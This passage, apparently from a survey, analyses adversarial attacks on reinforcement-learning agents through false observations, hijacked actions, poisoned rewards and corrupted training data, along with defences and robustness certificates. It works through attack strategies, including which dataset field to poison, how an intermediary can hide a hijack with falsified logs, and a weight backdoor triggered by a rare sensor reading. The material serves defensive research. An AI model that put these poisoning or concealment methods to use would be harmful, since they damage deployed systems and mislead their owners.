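Unreliable observations make a victim's problem harder even when the attacker makes no decisions. Suppose the sensor is jammed and always reads "bench", and the robot is equally likely to start in either place. Without memory, its best strategy is to always stay, which is worth 5 on average. With memory, it can use the earlier strategy of staying once and working out where it is from the reward, which doesn't need the sensor and is worth 9.05 on average. In general, then, the best defence and the best attack both depend on the victim's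 history, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

The hardness proof uses the same kind of attacker. It starts with any POMDP in which each state s produces a fixed observation o(s), and sets the feasible set to B(s) = {o(s)}, so the attacker can make only one report in each state. The best defence against this attacker is the best policy for the POMDP. Approximating the best policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, so approximating the best defence is also NP-hard, even if both players may use only current information (Proposition 5).

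This result concerns the worst case over all problems. No efficient method is likely to protect the agent in every problem with false observations, but the two-place robot is easy to protect, and agents in other such problems may be too.

### When the best defence is easy to compute

Without false observations, the victim always knows the true state when it chooses an action, and the game becomes an ordinary turn-based one. McMahan and colleagues give two results for this case:

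| | Proposition 6 | Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fully observable | Fully observable |
| False observations | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rewards | Finitely many values, or no reward attacks | The same |
| Attacker's aim | To minimise the victim's reward | Any |
| Length of the problem | Unlimited, with discounting | A fixed number of steps |
| Computing the defence | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
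| Learning the defence | Polynomial number of interactions | Not covered |

The attacker may still change states, actions and rewards, separately or together. The proof of Theorem 2 considers only policies that depend on the current state and step number. McMahan and colleagues say it is unclear whether a victim with memory could do better.

The method behind Theorem 2 is backward induction, which solves the last step first. Against action attacks, it works as follows:

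1. Set the values of both players after the last step to 0.
2. Take a step h, a state s and an action a that the victim might choose. Find the attacker's best replies:

   BR(s, a) = argmax over a† in B(s, a) of { g(s, a†, R(s, a†)) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a†) V_attacker(s′) }

3. Work out what a is worth to the victim if the attacker picks the reply that hurts it most:

   min over a† in BR(s, a) of { R(s, a†) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a†) V_victim(s′) }

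4. Repeat this for every a, and make the action with the highest result the victim's choice in state s at step h.
5. Record both players' values for s, do the same for every other state, and go back to step h − 1.

On the second line, V_attacker and V_victim are already known for step h + 1, so the attacker can choose its reply by a simple comparison. It replies after seeing a, so neither player needs to randomise. (The version here computes the attacker's immediate reward from the action carried out, as the meta-MDP does, whereas the paper's main text uses the victim's own action a.)

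A variant of the robot problem shows how the defence can change a policy. Suppose the corridor also has a bench, where staying earns 2, but a camera watches only the original bench. The attacker can hijack the motors only in the corridor. The robot acts for three steps, and rewards are not discounted. At the original bench, the robot picks the action with the larger total reward, and in the corridor the attacker picks the one with the smaller.

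| Steps left | Bench: stay | Bench: move | Value at the bench | Corridor: stay | Corridor: move | Value in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

Without an attacker, a robot at the bench should move at once and earn 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. If it tries this under attack, the attacker sends it straight back and it earns only 1. The defended robot stays where the camera is and earns 3.

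### The defended route through the grid

McMahan and colleagues tried the method on the 10-by-10 lava grid from their attack experiment. The shortest route from the top-left cell to the bottom-right goal takes 18 of the 20 steps, so the victim earns 1 on each of steps 18, 19 and 20. The attacker can act only in the unmonitored top-right and bottom-left parts of the grid.

| Attack | Usual route | Defended route |
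|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Optimal observation attack | −100 | 3 |
| Optimal true-state attack | 0 | 3 |
| Optimal action attack | −160 | 3 |

The usual route passes through the top-right region, and none of the attacked victims reaches the goal. With a penalty of 20 per entry into lava, −100 corresponds to five entries and −160 to eight. The true-state attack would look worse if the victim were also penalized for being placed in lava.

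The defended route passes between the two regions and is just as short. The attacker never can act, so the route is safe on every surface at once, including observations, which Theorem 2 excludes. This protection depends on the map, because the designer knew exactly where attacks were possible and a route of full value avoided those places. If the attacker could also reach a cell on the route next to lava, the guarantee would fail, and the victim could lose 20 from a single push. If every route crossed an attackable region, the best defence would earn less than 3 whenever the attacker could delay the victim there. McMahan and colleagues accept that an optimal defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker, and recommend better detection to shrink the feasible sets.

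### Defending a learner against false rewards

The game includes reward attacks, but it scores the victim on the rewards it receives, r†, not on those the environment produced. Suppose work at the bench earns 1 but the attacker can report it as 0, while another job earns 0.5 and the attacker can't change its rewards. Under the game's solution, the robot takes the other job, although it would earn more real reward at the bench. That may suit an agent whose earnings depend on the reported rewards, but a designer usually cares about the real ones.

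In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) seek a policy that performs well under the real rewards. The victim receives a complete reward function R†, which may be poisoned, and computes a policy from it. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean distance, that makes the target policy π† score higher than every other deterministic policy by a margin m. A policy's score is its expected discounted reward times 1 − γ.

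An attacker that keeps its changes this small leaves traces, because it lowers a competing policy's score only until that score is exactly m below the target policy's. If changing one action of the target policy lowers its score by exactly m, the victim should suspect that the attacker has made that change look worse than it is. If the score falls by more than m, the attacker had no reason to make the change look worse.

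The victim considers every true reward function that this attacker would have turned into R†, and maximises its score under the worst of them. Let ψ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Theorem 1 turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly:

maximise Σ ψ(s, a) R†(s, a), subject to

Σ ψ(s, a) [ ψ′(s, a) − ψ_π†(s, a) ] ≥ 0 for every suspicious one-action change

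where the sums run over all states and actions and ψ′ belongs to the target policy with that one change. The constraint makes the victim's behaviour overlap with the suspicious alternative at least as much as with the target. The resulting policy's true score is never lower than its score under R†, so the victim can read a guarantee off the poisoned rewards. McMahan and colleagues write that this defence can't be computed efficiently, which doesn't fit the linear program.

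The smallest example is a robot with one decision, whether to sort parcels for a reward of 1 or idle for 0. To make idling better by m = 0.1, the attacker lowers the reward for sorting to 0.45 and raises the reward for idling to 0.55. An undefended robot then idles and earns a true reward of 0. The defended robot sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and concludes that the true rewards are 0.45 + x for sorting and 0.55 − x for idling, for some unknown x ≥ 0. If it idles more than half the time, a large x could make its score arbitrarily low. If it sorts more than half the time, it earns slightly less than 0.5 when x = 0. It therefore flips a coin, which earns 0.5 whatever x is and so recovers half of the reward lost to the attack.

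The robot needs a good estimate of m. If it assumes that m is at most 0.05, the gap of 0.1 looks genuine and the robot idles, just as it would with no defence (Theorem 6). If nobody has tampered with the rewards and they are 0.45 and 0.55, a robot that allows for m = 0.1 flips a coin unnecessarily and loses 0.05 on average. An attacker who knows the assumed limit can choose a larger margin, but must then make larger changes.

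In a four-state chain, the target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the optimal policy 0.34. (The figure's caption attributes the −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but if that were right, the defence would not be the improvement that Banihashem and colleagues describe.) In two other small problems, the defended policy clearly outperformed the target policy whenever the assumed limit was at least as large as the attacker's margin. Adding random errors to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because the errors hid the exact gaps that reveal tampering.

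Many of the poisoning attacks in the earlier section don't minimise their changes in this way. An attacker who leaves idling at 0 and lowers sorting to −0.1 also creates a gap of 0.1, but the robot would then not consider the true rewards of 1 and 0. The coin flip still earns 0.5 here, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

### Certificates for a whole episode

NP-hardness applies to finding the best defence against false observations. A designer can still prove a lower bound for a policy that already exists. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this by adding random noise to every observation before the victim acts on it. The attacker has one budget ε for the whole episode:

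√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ ε

where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t. The victim adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If σ is large compared with ε, the noisy false observations look much like noisy true ones, so the attack can't change the outcome much.

The attacker may adapt each change to what has happened so far, which complicates the proof. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes the solution. For the purpose of the bound, every such attacker can be replaced by one who spends the whole budget on a single coordinate of the first observation. That leaves a comparison between two normal distributions whose centres are ε apart. Their total variation distance is

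2Φ( ε / 2σ ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No attack within the budget can change the probability of any outcome by more than this.

Suppose the robot with the distance sensor (bench at 0 metres, corridor at 4, dividing line at 2) faces an attacker with a total budget of 2.1 metres. The robot's total reward is between 0 and 10, so the attack can lower the expected total reward by at most 10 times the distance above.

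| Noise σ | Value from the bench without an attack | Certified value under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None |
| 1 metre | 9.57 | 2.5 |
| 2 metres | 7.21 | 3.2 |

More noise raises the guarantee but makes the robot misread its position more often when nobody is attacking. The certificate is also loose, because it ignores how easily the robot recovers from a mistake. A budget of 2.1 metres allows only one false reading, so the robot without noise would still get 8.1. The exact answer is easy to compute for a two-place problem, but for a video game a bound like this may be the only guarantee available.

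Such bounds can be informative in larger tasks. In Pong and in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the smoothed agents' certified minimum reward under any attack was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under a tested attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained tighter bounds by using the whole reward distribution. The improvement grew with the attacker's budget, especially in the video game Freeway, and shrank as the noise increased.

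The 2026 work on risk-sensitive certificates replaces the expected reward with (1/β) log E[exp(βX)], where X is the total reward and β is negative. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the mean of X plus β/2 times its variance, so it penalises policies whose reward varies widely. In Lunar Lander, Cartpole and a machine-replacement problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, particularly against large attack budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered the bounds again. The method estimates the bound from simulated runs, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% rather than with certainty.

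A smoothing certificate covers a policy only when it runs with the added noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) tested smoothing on agents that must find routes without colliding. Adding the noise cut their success rate to about 65% even without an attack, regardless of training method. The paper therefore deploys the agents without noise, which leaves them with no guarantee, and reports the certificate only as a check on how smooth the trained policy is.

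### Does protection on one surface help on another?

In one case, a defence against one kind of attack provably works against another. A defence against action attacks also protects a fixed policy against observation attacks, because every observation attack on that policy has an equivalent action attack. If the policy keeps a certain value when an attacker replaces any k of its actions, it keeps at least that value when an attacker falsifies any k of its observations. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* includes a bound on value for a limited number of changed actions in Cartpole.

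The argument doesn't work in the other direction, and the robot that always stays is a counterexample. It is also much weaker for the takeover probability α. A false reading can reverse a deterministic policy's choice, but an attacker who takes over actions can be sure of doing the same only if α = 1. Neither argument covers a learner, which false rewards can mislead even if it sees every state correctly and its actions are always carried out.

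Experiments could show whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to others in practice, but many test only one attack surface. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested six trained agents that played Lunar Lander or drove on a simulated highway. Each agent faced three attacks or none, with eight defence settings, one of which was no defence. This gave 192 configurations, each run for 600 episodes. Every attack falsifies observations, and every defence processes the observations before the agent sees them.

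Each score below is the average return over a range of attack sizes, divided by the return without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss. DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning. FGSM changes the observation in one gradient step, and PGD uses ten smaller steps.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last three observations | Rounding to 4 bits | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
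| Lunar Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defences did more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces any observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted, so a false alarm leaves the agent acting on old information. Averaging observations over time helped in the hardest Lunar Lander case, but it nearly halved the SAC agent's highway score, which the attacks had barely affected. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that averaging consistently performs well.

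A high score in this benchmark doesn't always mean that an agent is robust. The highway agent trained with PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every defence in the results table, as one would expect from an agent that takes the same actions whatever it sees, like the robot that always stays. The attacks are also weaker than the game requires. They target the agent's network without accounting for the defence and use only the current observation, so an attacker who had studied the whole system might do more damage.

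Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *RobustRLlib*. They trained agents with standard and robust methods, froze their policies, and then disturbed their observations, actions, dynamics and timing. In one comparison of 16 methods under 44 disturbances, methods didn't reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for. ATLA with the smoothness regulariser, which trains against false observations, had the best results against both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Perhaps an agent that often acts on false information in training also learns to recover from wrong actions. Training with randomly varied physics worked best against changed dynamics and delayed actions.

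These results are encouraging for transfer between observations and actions, but they mix deliberate attacks with random noise and miscalibration. They don't test poisoned rewards, because the policies no longer learn during the tests. Gu and colleagues do test disturbed rewards during training, on HalfCheetah.

Robust methods also lose much of their advantage as disturbances get stronger. Across a larger set of 220 disturbances, they beat standard methods by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are reference scores. Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances at once in two tasks, Hopper and a robot arm that pushes an object. They tested the strongest method that learns by interacting (ATLA with the regulariser) and the strongest that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Both fell below half of their undisturbed scores, and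 the combination did more damage than any single disturbance in it. Chen and colleagues modelled these combinations on the conditions robots meet outside the simulator, so an attacker who coordinated the same disturbances could do even more harm.

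## Which kind of attack fits which threat?

People usually describe a threat as a story, such as a rival firm jamming a robot's sensor or some of a chatbot's raters lying. To apply any of the theorems, a designer has to translate the story into a formal description that specifies which surfaces are open to attack, the feasible sets, the attacker's objective g, and whether the victim is fixed or learning.

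### From a story to a specification

Five questions produce the translation:

1. What can the attacker write to? Each value it can replace is an open surface, and every other feasible set contains only the true value. Reading a value is a separate matter. Someone who watches the robot through a window knows its state but can't change it.
2. Will the victim learn from the altered value? A false reward normally matters only if it does, or if someone will train its successor on its logs. In either case, false observations and actions can also have effects that outlast the attack.
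3. What does the attacker want? The answer determines g, which is −r for damage and rewards matching actions for a target policy π†. If the attacker can alter rewards, r should be the real reward and not the reported one.
4. What does the attacker know and see? The answer decides whether it can compute the best attack, has to learn it by interacting, or faces a POMDP because it can't see the true state.
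5. Which limit would hold in practice? A physical limit or a monitoring system restricts the feasible set at each step. A battery, a bribe or a subscription fee restricts the total, so the attacker's state needs a counter.

The second question needs care when the victim learns from logs, because hijacking a motor and editing a log both leave a record in which the logged action isn't the one that produced the outcome. Hijacking the motor changes what the robot does, whereas editing the log does no harm until someone trains on it.

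### Five common threats

| Threat | Open surface | Victim | Likely aim | Realistic limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed sensor | Observation | Usually fixed | Damage, or a detour | Largest shift the device can cause; number of bursts |
| Compromised actuator or command link | Action | Usually fixed | Damage | Share of commands α; a jammer can only pass a command on or drop it |
| Falsified ratings or preference labels | Reward | Learning | Target policy | Rating scale; number of raters or labels |
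| Contributor to a training dataset | Recorded states, actions, rewards and next states | Learning from a fixed file | Target policy, or damage | Share of the records; values that pass the file's checks |
| Intermediary who controls several channels | Observation, action and reward | Either | Any | The messages must agree with each other and with any outside check |

An attacker who manipulates ratings can change the reward only by a limited amount. If the reward is the average of 100 ratings on a five-point scale, an attacker with three accounts can shift it by at most 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12 points, so Δ is 0.12.

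Preference labels fit the reward surface less neatly. A label records only which of two answers a person preferred. Developers typically train a reward model on many labels, and the agent learns from that model, so a flipped label can also shift the rewards for similar answers. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) mentions annotators who deliberately assign higher rewards to harmful responses. The 2026 work on corrupted human feedback caps the number of labels such an attacker can flip.

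An intermediary can use one channel to hide what it does on another, which makes it more dangerous than its separate powers suggest. Suppose the robot checks every reading and reward against what it expects. It starts at the bench, receives a true reading and chooses "stay". An attacker who controls only the sensor can't mislead it without failing the check. An intermediary can hijack this one command, drive the robot into the corridor, and report "bench" and a reward of 1. From then on it leaves the motors alone and repeats the same report. The robot stands in the corridor and earns nothing, but its log places it at the bench, earning 1 at every step. Although the policy is fixed, the false reward matters because the true reward would fail the check. To catch the attack, the owner needs a channel that the intermediary doesn't control, such as a count of the parts finished at the bench.

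### Two cases worked through

The first case takes place at test time and uses the robot with the distance sensor (corridor at 4 metres, dividing line at 2). Someone outside the window has a device that can shift a reading by up to 3 metres and has enough battery for three bursts.

In the second case, a company trains the robot on a file of 1,000 records. Each record holds a place, an action, a reward and the next place. There are four pairs of place and action, with 250 records for each. The company averages the records for each pair and plans with the averages. One supplier provides 300 of the records, 75 for each pair, and wants the robot to get stuck in the corridor.

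| | Spoofed sensor | Poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Open surface | Observation | All four fields of the supplier's own records |
| Victim | Fixed policy | Learns from the file |
| Aim | g = −r | "Stay" becomes the best action in the corridor |
| Knowledge | The robot's place, its policy and the environment | The training method and the environment |
| Feasible set | Readings within 3 metres of the truth | The two places, the two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 |
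| Budget | k = 3 bursts | 300 of 1,000 records |

The first attacker's problem has only eight states, one for each combination of place and number of bursts left. As in the earlier example with a limited number of false readings, the attacker should save every burst for the bench, which lowers the robot's value from 10 to 5.31.

The attack does less damage if the attacker can't see the robot. Such an attacker might add 3 metres three times in a row and waste the second burst, because the robot is then in the corridor, where a reading of 7 metres still means "corridor". The value then falls only to 6.56. The designer can also use the specification to decide where to intervene. Shielding would end the attack if it kept the shift below 2 metres, but reducing the shift from 3 metres to 2.5 would achieve nothing.

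The experiment by Clark and colleagues, who sent a navigating robot down false routes, demonstrated an attack of this kind.

The supplier in the second case could replace a single field with its other possible value in all 300 records. Whether this works depends on the field:

| Field that the supplier swaps | Share of the file needed to change the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Reward | More than 50% |
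| Action | More than 50% |
| Next place | More than 50% |
| Place | More than about 28% |

With 30% of the file, the supplier should therefore swap the place. A record that should read "bench, stay, 1, bench" becomes "corridor, stay, 1, bench", which makes waiting in the corridor look like a way to earn a reward and reach the bench. Planning with the averages gives staying in the corridor a value of 4.69 and moving a value of 4.61. The robot learns to stay wherever it is. If it starts at the bench, it works as usual, so a test from there would not reveal the attack. If it starts in the corridor, it never earns a reward.

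### Corrupted datasets in larger tasks

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the second kind of attack on neural networks in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded experience and can't interact with the environment. They took recorded runs of three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper), altered one field in 30% of the records, trained several algorithms on the result and tested them in a clean environment.

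The random version shifted each number in a state, action or next state by up to one standard deviation of that number across the file, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. The adversarial version used 100 gradient steps to find values within the same one-standard-deviation range that a previously trained agent rated low, and reversed the sign of rewards.

The scores below are averages over the three tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. IQL (implicit Q-learning) imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem to have worked well. RIQL is Yang and colleagues' more robust version of IQL. EDAC trains many Q functions and penalizes actions on which the functions disagree.

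| Altered field | IQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, random | RIQL, adversarial | EDAC, random | EDAC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 34.4 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Action | 63.3 | 31.0 | 72.7 | 53.8 | 77.1 | 33.4 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 57.8 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 15.2 | 39.6 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 9.3 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Which field does the most damage when corrupted depends on the learner. EDAC scored highest of the seven algorithms when actions were randomly corrupted, but it learned almost nothing when states or next states were corrupted. Behaviour cloning scored exactly the same with corrupted rewards as with corrupted next states, because it copies the recorded actions and uses neither.

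False next states hurt IQL most. Its target for each record is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and a few false next states produce extreme targets. A squared error weights these outliers heavily, so RIQL instead uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one. RIQL also rescales the observations and takes a cautious estimate from several Q functions. On Hopper with random next-state corruption, these changes raised the score from 1.3 to 51.5.

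Averaged across all four fields, adversarial changes hurt every algorithm more than random noise did, as Yang and colleagues report. But when only states were changed, all seven algorithms scored higher on average with adversarial changes than with random noise. The attack used gradient steps to find states that an old agent rated badly, and these may not be the changes that most damage a new agent's training. The scores therefore don't show how much harm the best poisoner could do by changing 30% of the records.

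The reward tests are milder still. Replacing 30% of the rewards with random ones that average 0 turns an average reward of r into 0.7r, and reversing the sign of 30% turns it into 0.4r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a learner that could average over enough data would lose nothing, and the damage comes from noise in a limited file. An attacker who chose which records to change could do far more. In the robot's file, reversing 30% of the rewards at random leaves the learned policy unchanged, but reversing the 250 rewards for staying at the bench, a quarter of the file, teaches the robot to leave.

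Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much IQL can lose to corruption, apart from its ordinary imitation errors:

loss ≤ [ 2 R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × √( M ζ / N )

where R_max is the largest reward, N the number of records, and M ≥ 1 measures how poorly the file covers the behaviour that IQL imitates. The total corruption ζ puts all four fields on one scale. False rewards and next states count by how far they can shift a one-step lookahead, while false states and actions count by the logarithm of how much they distort the recorded action frequencies.

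For the robot, the bound's leading factor is 200 and the largest possible loss is 10. An erased reward adds 2 to ζ, and a false next place can add 20. Even with M = 1, the bound becomes uninformative once one record in 800 has an erased reward, or one in 8,000 has a false next place. The guarantee that the loss vanishes in large files also requires ζ to grow more slowly than N, but the experiments corrupt a constant 30%. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why IQL performed as well as it did in those experiments.

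### Smaller files and mixed corruption

Yang and colleagues' ranking of algorithms changed on smaller datasets. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, kept only 10% of the runs for the same three bodies and 1% for a simulated robot hand, and added several kitchen tasks. With random corruption of 30% of the states, actions or rewards, RIQL averaged 29.3, slightly less than behaviour cloning at 31.1. A Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the rewards still to come, averaged 45.1 without added protection against corruption.

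Their robust version, RDT, averaged 57.8. It randomly drops parts of its internal representation during training, gives less weight to records it predicts badly, and eventually replaces suspicious actions and rewards with its own predictions. But Xu and colleagues chose some of its settings according to which field they had corrupted, and RDT repaired actions only in the action tests and rewards only in the reward tests. A company that doesn't know what its supplier has altered couldn't tune the defence this way.

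Xu and colleagues also store the data as whole runs, in which each reading appears once, as both the next state of one step and the state of the following step. Yang and colleagues treat each record separately, so a false next state needn't match the state in the following record. Storing whole runs leaves three fields to corrupt instead of four, and one false reading damages two steps. For the robot, random swaps of the place readings change the learned policy once they affect about 22% of a file of whole runs, compared with 28% when the attacker can swap only the first place in each record. The version with whole runs is the better model of a hacked sensor log.

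One of their tests combines poisoned training data with false observations at test time. RDT remained stable even at the largest observation change, while the ordinary Decision Transformer and RIQL lost much of their performance. RORL, which was built to withstand false observations at test time, failed because its training data were corrupt. The test-time attacker was fairly weak, though. It drew 50 false observations and picked the one that most changed the action of a separate IQL policy, rather than the victim's action.

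Later work keeps much of this design, but its "mixed" settings corrupt a larger share of records than the stated rate. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) corrupts the four fields in turn, drawing a new random set of records each time. At a rate of 30%, about 76% of the records (1 − 0.7⁴) end up with at least one corrupted field. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) mixes corrupted observations, actions and rewards at 30%, which affects about 66% of the records.

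In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025), the victim learns first from a corrupted dataset and then online, where the corruption has its own rate. This matches an attacker who supplies training data and later gains access to a live channel.

### Why equal noise isn't an equal attack

Gu and colleagues use their Robust-Gymnasium benchmark to disturb an agent's observations, actions and rewards. In one set of tests, they added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a PPO agent controlling HalfCheetah. They added the noise either during both training and testing or only during testing. More noise led to lower scores, and the scores fell faster when the agent had been trained without noise.

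In the reward experiments, the agent was trained with noise and then tested without it. The description gives the larger noise level as 0.5 in one place and 0.15 in another. Some noise during training seemed to improve test scores. In a version of HalfCheetah that two agents control together, noise on the observations, actions or rewards of both agents lowered performance, and noise affecting only some of the agents did less harm.

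A standard deviation of 0.1, like the limits ε and Δ, is in different units on different surfaces. Noise also has different kinds of effects on them. A learner can average out noise in its rewards over many samples, but a robot that misreads its position makes the wrong move before it can average its readings.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as Yang and colleagues do for states and actions, removes the units but not the other differences. They made the range for random rewards thirty times wider because small changes had hardly affected offline learners. This is a sensible way to build a test that separates good algorithms from bad ones, but once a researcher has adjusted each attack's strength until it does visible damage, the results can't show which surface is the most vulnerable.

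Timing also matters. On Ant, Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations at the same strength either every 50 steps or every 100 steps, and the more frequent disturbance did more harm. Even for an attack on a single surface, a description therefore needs to include the frequency as well as the noise level.

Noise also isn't aimed at the victim's weak points. The benchmark's language-model attacker is more deliberate, but its prompt limits it to a slight revision of the state and gives better robustness as the purpose. A real attacker would not have to keep the changes small or aim to improve robustness.

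Some agents also receive a measured safety cost, which the three surfaces leave out. Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms that keep this cost low while maximising reward, and added noise to the cost that the agent observed. One algorithm quickly got worse, while the other did better with the noise than without it. An attacker who can falsify this cost could make a dangerous action look safe without changing the reward. The meta-MDP could include this attack by adding one more subtime and a feasible set for the cost.

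### Threats outside the three surfaces

Wu and colleagues list five targets of attack in their survey: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The environment and the policy need separate treatment because an attacker can change either without altering any message.

An opponent who plays by the rules is one such attacker. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a rival agent that can't change the victim's observations, actions or rewards and influences it only by how it behaves. From the victim's side, a rival with a fixed policy ν is part of the environment:

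P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the rival's action. A second robot that parks in the doorway whenever ours wants to return to the bench changes the transition probabilities in this way, and every reading our robot receives is true. Robust MDPs are the natural model for the defender, with an uncertainty set that contains only what the rival's legal moves can bring about. For the rival, a victim with a fixed policy is again one more random mechanism, so it faces an ordinary MDP if it can see the state.

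Jiang and colleagues use one language model to write reward functions for the rival and another to pick the best one after short training runs. In a simulated sumo match, earlier methods rewarded the rival mainly for winning. The generated rewards also include penalties for tilting and bonuses for throwing the victim off balance. A second stage looks for critical states, where a bad action harms the victim most. In those states, it rewards the rival for small changes in the victim's observations that cause large changes in its actions. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods.

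Their threat model requires more access to the victim than it first appears to. The rival can see the victim's observations as well as its own. To find the critical states, the method replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones and measures how much its performance falls. The rival can't do this during a real match, so it needs a copy of the victim to practise on.

Changes to the physical world are harder to classify. One test is whether the change would alter what a perfect sensor reports. If someone moves the robot or blocks the door, a perfect sensor reports the change, so the attack is on the true state or the transition probabilities. If someone paints a pattern at the bench that makes the robot's camera take it for the corridor, a perfect sensor still reports "bench", so the attack is on the observation. This observation attack is unusual because the attacker acts once and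 the false reading returns every time the robot looks at the pattern. A budget that counts false readings would therefore overstate how much the attacker has to do.

Gu and colleagues' benchmark includes physical changes such as stronger gravity, longer limbs and a second robot arm that gets in the way. In two of its tasks, a robot arm opens a door or lifts an object. The door's distance and handle height vary together, as do the object's position and colour. ATLA, which trains against false observations, was less robust on these tasks than RSC, a method that generates extra training data while it learns. A designer who expects physical tampering therefore can't assume that training against false observations will be enough.

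An attacker who alters the victim's model weights replaces its policy π. In the meta-MDP, this changes only how the victim responds to observations, without altering any messages. It can do as much harm as complete control over the motors if the behaviour the attacker wants depends only on what the victim observes. The attacker also needs no access once the victim is running.

An attacker could alter the weights so that the robot behaves normally except after one rare reading, then supply that reading through the sensor when it wants the effect. Comparing the robot's commands with what its motors did exposes many action attacks, but it would not expose this one, because the robot itself chose the harmful action. To detect the change, the owner would have to compare the weights with a trusted copy.
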